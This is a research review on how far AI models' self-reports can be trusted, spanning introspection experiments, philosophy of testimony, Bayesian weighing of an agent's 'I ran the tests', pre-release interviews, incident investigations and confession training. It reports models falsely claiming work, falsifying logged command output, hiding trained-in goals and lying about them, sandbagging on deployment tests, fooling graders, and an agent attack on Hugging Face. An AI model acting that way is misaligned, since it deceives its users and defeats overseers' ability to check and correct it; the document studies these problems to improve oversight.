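When asked without further explanation whether a concept had been injected, the same model almost always answered no. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. Signs of the injection were visible in the model's inner layers but weakened in the last few layers before the output.

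The model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had changed its weights, so it probably couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. The same document also reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's denial that it detects anything may therefore reflect the prompt more than the information the model has.

### How a model finds the injection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, answer another part of the objection. They showed three small open models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The text was the same in every case. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its answer, so it couldn't use its own writing as a clue.

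Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. On average, Llama 3.1 8B named the correct one in 44% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. The models rarely pointed to a position where the concept's name was written in the text instead of injected. Injecting random numbers of the same size didn't lead them to the right position either. Their success therefore required more than an odd word in the text or a large change in the activations.

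Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible among the models' attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They found two groups. Gate heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it names.

The researchers tested this by combining activations from different trials. They took the gate heads' output from one trial and the router heads' output from another, with the injection at a different position in each. The models named the position from the router heads' trial 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the gate heads' trial only 3% to 5% of the time. When the gate heads' output came from a trial with no injection, the models were much more likely to answer "none", even if the router heads' output carried information about a position.

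This shows how a change inside a model can cause an accurate report about where it happened. It could also explain why a model can deny an injection that it has information about, since the gate heads may not respond to it. The gate heads responded more strongly to concepts that the models located more accurately, even though those concepts didn't produce much larger changes in the activations.

The experiment has limits. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some settings. When its number labels were shuffled, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also didn't repeat Singh and colleagues' three-option test. Locating the source of a disturbance is more useful than only detecting one, but a model that can do so could still be reacting to anything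 unusual.

### Asking can change the state

Users usually ask a model how confident or interested it is without injecting a concept, and hope that the answer describes a state the model was already in. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested whether such answers do this in eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Over 100 conversations with each model, they asked it to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. They compared its ratings with the output of probes, which are formulas that estimate such a state from the model's activations.

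To check the probes, the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction that a probe measures, and a separate model judged that the replies had become, for example, happier. This shows that the probes measure something that affects how the model writes, but not that the model feels anything.

The ratings had little to do with the model's state before the question. Even where the two were reliably linked, the earlier state explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the state just after the question explained 13.6%. The question changed the probes' readings a lot, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. Larger models' ratings were no more closely related to the earlier state than smaller models' ratings were.

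A rating also usually wasn't specific to the state it named. It followed that state's probe more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings were partly grounded in the model's internal states, since pushing the activations along a probe usually changed the ratings in the expected direction. But a user who reads "7" can't tell whether it reflects interest, happiness or the effect of the question. The same problem could affect a coding agent that rates its confidence in a fix after the programmer asks.

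### Which reports can rise above the schema

The best results so far concern stable tendencies. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character and compared the average with a pattern estimated from 16 choices. A coding agent could similarly learn from its training to prefer fixes in parsers, and describe this preference correctly even if no document mentions it. These experiments don't show whether it could also do something harder, which is to say why it chose the parser on a particular occasion.

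Size helps with some reports but not all. Of the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues trained in the normal way, only the largest came to report its new preferences well. Among Gemma 4 models, some training runs produced faithful reports at 31 billion parameters, but none did in a much smaller version. The Gemma models' reports either improved together with their choices, without the delay seen in Qwen, or stayed poor. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models the more capable ones weren't consistently better. Newer, stronger models may do better on any of these tests.

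Training can matter more than size. In Lindsey's experiment, models trained only to predict text often claimed injections that hadn't happened, and showed no net ability to detect real ones. Plunkett and colleagues found that training a model on correct reports also improved its reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. When GPT-4o had to imagine the tastes of new characters itself, the correlation between its reports and its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 after this training.

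However, such training rewards correct reports regardless of how the model produces them. It could therefore teach a model to base its reports on the process behind its choices, or only to confabulate more accurately. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the model's preferences after the training, without training it further on reporting. If the reports changed to match, they would probably be based on that process. If they still described the old preferences, the model would have learned a description of those preferences.

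A grounded report can also include invented details. When Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected concept related to shouting, it also called the thought "overly intense". Lindsey could verify that the model had detected and correctly named the concept, but could not verify that description. The model may have taken it from the way people write about intrusive thoughts. Similarly, a coding agent might correctly report that it prefers to fix parsers, then add that it had compared three other places first. It might invent that comparison because careful programmers usually make one.

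A developer could test whether an agent's self-reports draw on its own inner states by training several copies to have different, randomly chosen preferences about where to put fixes, using only examples of finished work. Each copy would then explain its preferences in a new session, with no log to read. If the explanations differed in the same way as the preferences, the copies would be reporting something they couldn't have inferred from general ideas about good programming. If every copy wrote that it fixes a bug wherever the most code will benefit, the explanations would reflect how programmers like to describe their work, not the preferences each copy was given.

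## How much a self-report should change what we believe

When an agent says it ran the tests, a programmer usually can't check by examining its activations or training copies of it. She has only the report and what she knows about similar reports. Philosophers have long argued about what entitles people to believe one another on such limited evidence, and she can use probability theory to calculate how much the report should change her mind.

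### Track records and default trust

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts, so trust should rise and fall with experience. He thought we should doubt witnesses who contradict each other or stand to gain from what they say, for example, and require stronger testimony for more unusual events.

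Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that a hearer may believe a statement unless she has a reason to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Reid compared testimony with perception, which we rely on without first proving that it works. He thought that God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy.

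In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady made two objections to Hume's demand that we know a speaker's track record before trusting them. First, to check whether Alice usually tells the truth, we often have to take Bill's word for something, which assumes part of what we wanted to prove. Second, we don't have time to check enough of what people tell us about history or medicine. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* says Coady sees testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory.

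Elizabeth Fricker defended a narrower version of Hume's demand, in which a hearer needs reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject. People are very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics, so it makes little sense to ask whether testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that this requirement is still too strict, because a tourist who gets directions from a stranger seems entitled to follow them.

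Jennifer Lackey takes a position between the two sides. She argues that a hearer needs some positive reason for trust, though a weaker one than Hume's followers require, and that the speaker must in fact be reliable. In her example, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational to believe it without knowing anything about how aliens write.

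Lackey also argues that speakers can pass on knowledge they don't have. A creationist teacher who doesn't believe in human evolution can still teach it accurately from a textbook, and her pupils can learn it from her.

These arguments apply differently to a coding agent. Reid relied on people's natural honesty, but an agent's habits come from training that may have rewarded claims of success, so trusting it by default would need a separate defence. Coady's point about the lack of checks is weaker here, because software can compare thousands of an agent's claims with its logs. But by Fricker's reasoning, an agent's record of correctly reporting which commands it ran doesn't show that it is right about why it ran them. And if Lackey is right about the teacher, the programmer can learn from an agent's report without settling whether the agent believes it.

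### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Some philosophers deny that a machine can testify at all. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that to assert something is to take responsibility for it, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible. They compare an AI system to the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Someone who knows the parrot's habits can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a measuring instrument. But the parrot can't answer for its claim, so a person has to vouch for it. Someone vouching for a machine may not need to understand how it works, since it may be enough to have watched it perform reliably over time.

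Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that these beliefs fit neither accounts of testimony, which assume a human speaker, nor accounts of instruments, which are about reading signs such as a fuel gauge rather than judging sentences. Freiman proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, calls chatbot output "quasi-testimony" and holds that it is literally meaningless, but that people can learn from it by treating it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) point out that people can also use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf.

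In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) uses a distinction between informants and sources that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. An informant is someone we can challenge and hold to standards, while a mere source, such as a thermometer, only supplies data. Users argue with chatbots and accept their corrections, so in practice they treat them as informants. Petruzella objects that many people stop doing so only when a chatbot describes its feelings, the case in which believing it might create moral obligations.

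Whether an agent can vouch for a claim like "I ran the tests" matters most for who is responsible for the claim, and less for how strongly a programmer should believe it. If the agent can't vouch for it, the programmer who passes it on to a customer is responsible for it, or perhaps the company that sold her the agent is.

Some philosophers hold that a speaker's personal assurance justifies belief in a way that evidence can't, and an agent that can't take responsibility for what it says presumably can't give such an assurance. In reply, Lackey imagines an eavesdropper who overhears a friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. The friend gave the assurance only to you, but the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe it. If so, the weight of a statement depends on how reliably it goes with the truth, even if its source can't take responsibility for it, like a parrot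 or a fuel gauge.

A model's reliability is harder to establish than a fuel gauge's, because a gauge measures one thing, while a model writes about almost anything and its answers can change with the wording of the question. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2024) that the ways people judge more familiar sources don't solve this problem.

### What "I ran the tests" is worth

Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), complains that Hume tried to weigh testimony without the mathematics his contemporaries were developing. Thomas Bayes and Richard Price were working out how evidence should change a probability. In modern terms, the weight of a statement is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if it is true than if it is false:

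*L* = *P*(statement | true) / *P*(statement | false)

The programmer converts her belief into odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) and multiplies them by the ratio *L*. If *L* is 1, her belief stays the same.

Suppose she thinks, before reading the report, that there is a 0.7 probability that the agent ran the tests. When it has run them, it says so 98% of the time. When it hasn't, it still says so 80% of the time, and otherwise it admits that it didn't. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any agent. In 1,000 such jobs, the results would be:

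| | Agent says it ran the tests | Agent admits it did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran them | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| It did not | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 926 | 74 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio of "I ran the tests" is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Her odds rise from 2.33 to 2.86, so her belief rises only from 0.70 to 0.74. This matches the table, where 686 of the 926 claims are true.

An admission is much stronger evidence. The agent admits to skipping the tests in 20% of the jobs where it skipped them and 2% of those where it ran them, a ratio of 10. An admission should therefore raise the programmer's belief that the agent skipped the tests from 0.3 to 0.81. But the agent makes an admission in only 74 of the 1,000 jobs.

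The claim is weak evidence because the agent so often makes it when it hasn't run the tests. Even if the agent made the claim every time it had run them, the ratio would be only 1.25. If it instead made the claim in only 5% of the jobs where it hadn't run them, the ratio would be almost 20, and her belief would rise to 0.98.

A good track record can hide this weakness. Suppose another agent runs the tests in 99% of jobs but reports on them the same way as the first. More than 99% of its claims to have run them will be true, so a follower of Hume who counted how often the reports matched the facts might trust them completely. Yet a report that it ran the tests only raises the probability that it did from 0.990 to 0.992. The programmer should trust this agent's work, but she can learn almost nothing from its reports about the jobs in which it skipped the tests.

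A report also can't be stronger evidence than the thing it describes. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) studies a game in which a model must judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Sometimes the model gets only a report of the colour, and the report is true 80% of the time.

Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, compared with 30% in the blue urn. Seeing a red chip then favors the red urn by a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If someone who reports colors correctly 80% of the time says the chip is red, the ratio is only 0.62/0.38, or 1.6, because the chip may have been blue. Similarly, passing tests are only evidence that a fix works, and a fallible report that they passed is weaker evidence.

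### Three agents that agree

The programmer might ask more agents. Earman reprints attempts from 1699 onwards to calculate how much several witnesses should add to the credibility of a claim. If the witnesses' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose three agents with the reporting habits described above worked on the same job, and all say that the tests ran. The combined ratio is 1.225³, or 1.84, and the programmer's belief rises from 0.70 to 0.81. She would need eleven such reports to reach 0.95.

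If all the agents wrongly say that the tests ran whenever one of them does, three matching reports are as likely as one, so the second and third add no evidence and her belief stays at 0.74. If the agents all give the same answer for a shared reason in half of the jobs and answer independently in the rest, her belief rises to 0.77.

Models share some errors, though how many depends heavily on the question. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found signs of this by having models predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Even when a model could see the exact questions, other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour at least as well (a correlation of 0.35) as its own predictions did (0.24). If five models all say that they would resist pressure, they may be repeating one common idea of how AI assistants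 behave.

Disagreement can be more informative. If two of the three agents say that the tests ran and the third says that they didn't, the programmer's belief that they ran should fall to 0.26, assuming independent errors. The one admission outweighs the two claims, whereas a majority vote would lead the programmer to conclude that the tests ran.

### Answers that come from training

Nobody can fill in a table like the one for the tests for statements about inner states. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions that such a statement must meet to count as evidence. It must be about the model that produces it, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The second condition is close to what researchers mean by a grounded report.

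Šekrst traced statements about machine consciousness through the training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Denials were almost absent from the general text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues later used to teach OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. Further training on people's preferences then suppressed claims of consciousness. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, most of the trained self-description disappeared.

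Šekrst uses the term "evidential laundering" for cases where developers train a model to make statements about its own consciousness and others then cite those statements as independent evidence. The criticism applies equally to claims of consciousness and denials of it. If training makes a model write "I am not conscious" whether or not this is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement gives no evidence either way. Petruzella calls the same difficulty a "credibility trap", since training a model to express uncertainty would make its uncertainty suspect too.

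A statement that came from training can still be informative. Models learned from their training that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and they are right because the texts they learned from depended, through historians' work, on what happened. Petruzella thinks the more important difference is that people can check claims about history but not claims about experience. For self-reports, the useful question is whether training made the report depend on the state it describes. Experiments suggest that reports of learned preferences and injected concepts sometimes do depend on those states. Such experiments can't settle the matter for consciousness, because researchers don't know how to set that state and then see whether the report follows. Šekrst's models were also very small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

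### Can a predictable error be corrected?

An optimist might accept that models confabulate and still hope to use their reports. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. When a model has no record to consult, it fills the gap from schemas.
2. People can find out what those schemas are.
3. Someone who knows how the schemas distort a report can correct for the distortion.
4. People can therefore rely on the corrected reports.

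Blandfort and Pawar's results partly support the first step. They tested nine kinds of behaviour in 12 model configurations from six developers. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves barely correlated with their measured behaviour (0.04). Their predictions about capable AI agents in general matched it slightly better (0.16). When the models could see the exact test questions, the correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.28 respectively. The models seem to have relied mostly on a schema, a general idea of AI assistants. But many confabulated details, such as an invented name or number, follow no schema that would let an outsider guess them.

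People can also learn something about how self-reports are distorted. When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower, on average, than for AI agents in general. Models' direct self-reports were 19 points below their measured behaviour on average, but 42 points below it on one test of harmful behaviour. Adding the average correction of 19 points to the self-reports on that test would still leave them about 23 points too low.

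A correction can also go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training changed the behaviour, so the new model's descriptions of itself partly described the old model. A developer who updates an agent might likewise change how often it skips tests or how often it hides this. The programmer's likelihood ratio would then be wrong, and she would have to measure it again.

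Even a correct and current figure for the bias can't restore lost information. The weighted-average model of human memory shows why. In the earlier example, the witness with the noisiest trace (*w* = 0.2) remembered a man of 190 cm as 180.4 cm tall on average. Someone who knows *w* and the category mean *C*, 178 cm, can work back from the witness's answer *R* to the trace:

*T* = (*R* − (1 − *w*)*C*) / *w* = (180.4 − 0.8 × 178) / 0.2 = 190

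This removes the bias but multiplies every random error in the answer by five, so the typical error rises from about 6 cm to 14 cm. If the witness remembered nothing and gave the category mean, *w* would be zero and the calculation would be impossible.

Some models give the same self-report even where their behaviour differs. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure in various exam subjects, and it answered 0% for every subject. Suppose its true rates in three subjects were 10%, 30% and 50%. Adding 30 points to each answer would make the average right, but the answers still wouldn't show in which subject it gave way most often. The other models' average behaviour was more informative, with a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's actual rates across the subjects.

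People can therefore rely on corrected reports only in a weak sense. If the illustrative figures are right, the programmer can correct for her agent's habit of claiming success and be 74% sure that it ran the tests. She won't be overconfident, but she still won't know whether it ran them this time. If she needs to be 95% sure before she releases the program, the agent's claim never changes what she does.

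The wording of a self-report can't help a reader much further, because a true report of the usual outcome looks just like an invented one. Hume wrote that whenever two young people of similar rank met twice, their neighbours started a rumour that they would marry, so sensible people ignored such rumours until they had better evidence. Some of those couples presumably did marry, but the neighbours would have said the same about the couples who didn't.

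A more detailed explanation may not help either. *Coherent Without Grounding* compared how often models acted successfully with how often they correctly explained what was happening. In one technical task, the success rate for actions was 31 percentage points higher than for explanations, and in another it was 30 points lower. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have used coherence to judge which ones to believe.

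Training a model to report accurately is a better way to make its reports informative than correcting them afterwards. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) rewarded open-weight models for accurately predicting their own behaviour, such as whether an edited prompt would change their answer, and their predictions improved overall. The paper doesn't take this as proof of privileged access. The programmer could still use such a model's reports while its work resembled the cases where someone had checked them. But if its behaviour changed, a report that wasn't grounded might not change with it.

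### When an unusual report deserves more weight

If typical claims are weak evidence, unusual ones may be stronger, but the events they describe are also less likely. Suppose the agent reports that a test failed because the computer's clock was set to the wrong year. Hume argued that unusual events need stronger testimony, and he defended an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost because nothing in his experience resembled it. But an agent that was only filling a gap would be unlikely to come up with this particular story.

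If a wrong clock makes a test fail in one of every 1,000 sessions, and the agent correctly reports the cause in 60% of those cases, a million sessions will produce 600 true reports. If the agent invents the same story in one of every 10,000 other sessions, there will also be about 100 false reports, and the probability that a given report is true will be 0.86. If it invents the story in one of every 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false reports, and the probability will fall to 0.38. An unusual report therefore deserves belief if the agent would invent it much more rarely than it would truthfully report it.

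A report that would be unusual from a person can be common from a model. For example, o3 claimed to have run code on an imaginary 2021 MacBook Pro, and that precise detail might have made the claim sound more like a memory. Several models independently invented the same odd name for a set of instructions, and a programmer might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

An unusual detail may also come from the question. If the programmer asks, "Was it the clock?", the agent is more likely to blame the clock whether or not the clock was wrong. Similarly, when the log is very long, the agent may report a strange failure that occurred in a different test.

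Admissions need the same caution. In one experiment, most models reversed a stated preference when the experimenter disagreed with it, so an agent might also confess under pressure to something it didn't do. Petruzella cites Lackey's work on people's false confessions, which tend to be believed even after they are retracted. Suppose when the programmer asks "Are you sure?", the agent says it skipped the tests in 60% of the jobs where it skipped them and 30% of those where it didn't. The likelihood ratio of the admission is then 2, not 10, and her belief that the agent skipped the tests rises from 0.3 to only 0.46.

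A model might also learn which statements people believe. If graders trusted reports that mentioned a small problem, training could teach an agent to mention one in every report, even when it had skipped all the tests. Mentions of small problems would then be as uninformative as "all tests passed".

Checking admissions against the logs could reveal such a habit, but only for claims the logs cover. In the insider-trading experiment, the models favoured concealment more strongly when the manager knew only what the models reported. If agents behave the same way at work, a likelihood ratio measured on claims people can check may be too high for claims they can't.

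## Using model statements in oversight

People who oversee language models rely on the models' statements in three main situations. They read agents' summaries of finished work, interview models before release, and ask models for explanations after something has gone wrong.

| Statement | What it can establish | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of work | Which problems the agent admits to, and where to look first | The log of its commands and the files it changed |
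| Answers in an interview before release | A possible hidden goal or habit to test for | The model's behaviour in situations where the habit would show, and its training data |
| Explanation of an incident | Possible motives | Reasoning text from the time, and reruns with the supposed motive removed |

### Summaries of records too long to read

A programmer can compare one agent's report with its log. A large investigation may involve more logs than anyone can read, so investigators have other models read them and then depend on those models' summaries.

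METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running the model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for them and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

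One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a case in which an agent had given a harmful code change an innocent-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the third agent might have overstated the problem.

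Such summaries are most useful for finding passages a person should read. METR's staff read selected passages, but these were hard to understand out of context, so the staff still had to trust the analysis agents a good deal.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because in at least 7% of them agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands. METR found only small and obvious falsifications but couldn't rule out subtler ones. An overseer who checks an agent's report against a log therefore needs a log that the agent can't alter.

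METR also checked whether its transcripts were complete. It took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of this messaging activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because they had gaps. METR could check the messages and transcripts against each other because OpenAI's systems had stored them separately.

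### Interviews before release

Auditors can ask a model whether it has hidden goals, but they usually don't know the right answer. To test how well such interviews work, some researchers train a secret into a model and others question it.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and had been further trained to deny it. They asked each model 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", four times each. Under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the models admitted their habit in 4% of answers on average. Under two prompts that encouraged disclosure more strongly, the average rose to 7% and 22%.

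A denial is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular secret. Even under the strongest prompt, 78% of answers from a model with the secret contain no admission, compared with about 99% from a model without it. One answer without an admission should lower the auditor's estimate only to 44%.

Admissions can be much stronger evidence, depending on what the model admits. Prasanna and colleagues trained new copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate each secretive model's answers to ordinary questions. Under the strongest prompt, and at the point in training when they admitted most, the copies admitted the secret habit in 65% of answers on average. A control copy, trained to imitate a model with no secret, seemed to admit 12 of the 14 habits in at most 1.5% of answers. For those 12 habits, an admission at the average rate would then have a likelihood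 ratio of more than 40.

The other two habits were promoting itself and building emotional bonds with users. The control copy seemed to admit each in up to 16.5% of answers. When pressed to name a goal, it often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. People commonly attribute these goals to commercial chatbots, so an outsider might have guessed them. The copies that had these two habits admitted them in 97% and 100% of answers, so an admission had a likelihood ratio of only about 6.

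A model can falsely admit to a habit even more easily when the question names it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models about four habits they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for newer Qwen models. Llama's rate may be higher here than for most habits in the other study because it only had to say yes, whereas the control copy in that study had to come up with the habit itself.

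Cooney and colleagues also question whether the models in such experiments are lying. A model that denies a habit is lying only if it believes it has the habit, and it may instead have learned to produce the denial without that belief. The researchers surveyed seven families of test models and found little evidence of the belief in most of them.

They therefore trained 13 models that stated the hidden belief in their chains of thought. One assumed that every user was a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it chose feminine forms. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its chain of thought that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this. It then told the user that it had no information about their gender.

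In that case, the chain of thought contradicted the answer. Automatic lie detectors that didn't read it did poorly on these 13 models. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers they classified correctly, was 0.50 to 0.65, and guessing would score 0.50. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers instructed ordinary models to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models that wrote their beliefs there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

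Interviews are therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for clearing a model. If a model says that it favours Russia, auditors can ask it the same policy question about several countries and compare the answers. If it denies having any hidden goal, that denial gives auditors little reason to skip such tests.

### Explanations after an incident

METR couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The investigators inferred motives mainly from the reasoning text the agents had written at the time, and reconstructed the context from the agents' messages.

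Reasoning text written before a decision has one clear advantage over a later interview, since the model can't have made it up in response to the investigator's question. It can still give the wrong reason, as when Qwen3-8B attributed a choice to a television show's popularity, though the choice depended largely on the show's place in a list.

METR had analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label every reason each agent seemed to give. The labels included an interest in the software that scored the agents' task (97 transcripts), an interest in solutions or other agents' work (89), and a wish to help other agents (21). The analysis agents judged the scoring software to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart.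 Some of the 97 agents that seemed to mention the scoring software as a reason might have joined the attack without that interest.

Reasoning text can also show what an agent believed, though explaining the belief may require evidence from outside the transcripts. The agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wrongly thought that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. In a forum discussion of the report, one reader called this belief a confabulation. Another replied that the task's public code did include such a check, so the agents might reasonably have assumed that OpenAI used it. The first reader agreed.

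Investigators could find out which motive mattered by restarting an agent from just before it decided to join, removing one supposed motive and seeing whether it still joined. For instance, they could tell it exactly how the scoring software worked. Another reader complained that METR seemed unable to run such experiments.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already called on companies to log such incidents and to study the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The studies would examine which motives drove the behaviour and how training and working conditions had produced them. The origin of those motives was outside the scope of the August investigation.

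Companies could make such work possible by preserving the model and the exact text each agent had in its context. Investigators could then also question the agent, though it would have little evidence beyond the text they could already read. The agent would help most by proposing a motive that nobody had considered and that a rerun could test.

### Training models to confess

In the confessions method that OpenAI described in December 2025, a model answers the user as usual. It then writes a separate report on the answer when prompted by a system message. In the report, the model must list every instruction and goal, stated or unstated, that the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met them, and describe any doubts or difficult judgements.

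During training, a second model scores the report only for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although it had written in its chain of thought that the counts might not be exact. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word-count requirement.

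Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might learn to be honest in the report even if it learns to cheat in the answer. Suppose that on a hard programming task an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. Once the model has used it, it can either deny or admit this in the confession. If the judge accepts a false denial with probability *d* and a true admission with probability *a*, admitting earns more on average when

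*a* > *d*

If a false denial works half the time, an admission has to convince the judge more than half the time to be the better strategy. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick. But if a fault is so subtle that the judge rarely notices it and often misunderstands an honest description of it, *d* may be higher than *a*, which favours denial.

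OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words and used it to score both answers and confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, which made the judge's verdicts on the answers less accurate. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour.

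OpenAI attributes most of these failures to real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. Confabulations may often have the same cause. A coding agent that writes "all tests passed" because such reports usually include that sentence may have no indication that it is false. A confession could still help if it had to quote the test program's output, since software could then search the log for the quotation.

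In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after bad behavior it made the model more likely to state plainly that its behavior had made it miss a goal, and less likely to say it was unsure.

The results seemed to get worse on one test, in which a score above 50% would stop developers from deploying the model, giving it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The researchers read the confessions and found that in most of the apparent failures, the model had admitted giving wrong answers but hadn't said why. An overseer could have used these confessions to learn what the model did, but would have needed other evidence to learn its motive.

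Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chains of thought as evidence for a monitor, a second model that looks for problems. Many of their tests checked whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer. On these tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. They point out that a model may confess honestly when asked about a problem but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions also worked for answers written without any chain of thought.

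### Willingness or knowledge?

Confession training could make a model more likely to report what its activations already represent, or help it detect faults it would otherwise miss. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first effect.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. Afterwards, the models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives under interrogation, even when pressured to conceal them. Admitting factual errors wouldn't have taught the models their objectives, so the training probably made them more willing to report information they already had.

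The copies trained by Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a model can learn about a secret habit more readily than it learns to hide it. For a few habits, the copies' admissions rose early in training and then fell. The researchers think the copies learned about these habits first and learned to hide them later. The fall largely disappeared when the copies imitated models that had never been trained to hide their habits.

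In more than 80% of its answers, one copy also reported a habit that its training examples couldn't have shown. The original model became much more cheerful as a conversation went on, but the copy was trained only on single replies.

However, a model that isn't hiding a habit may still be unable to describe it. The 14 models had learned their habits from invented documents about a fictional model with the habit. Models trained this way readily described the habit when asked, before they were trained to keep it secret. Other models had learned the same habits from example conversations, and they rarely described them even though they had no training in secrecy. Atkinson and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3, which learned to choose according to new preferences before it could report them.

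The contrast also suggests that the models which did describe their habits may have been repeating what the documents had taught them to write about themselves, without observing their own behaviour.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage when it confesses, because it can use the activations it computed while writing its answer, but they hadn't tested this. They propose checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's. If they are equally accurate, the training has probably taught the model to read transcripts carefully, and an overseer could use a different model instead. If the model does better on its own answers, researchers would still have to compare it with a nearly identical model.

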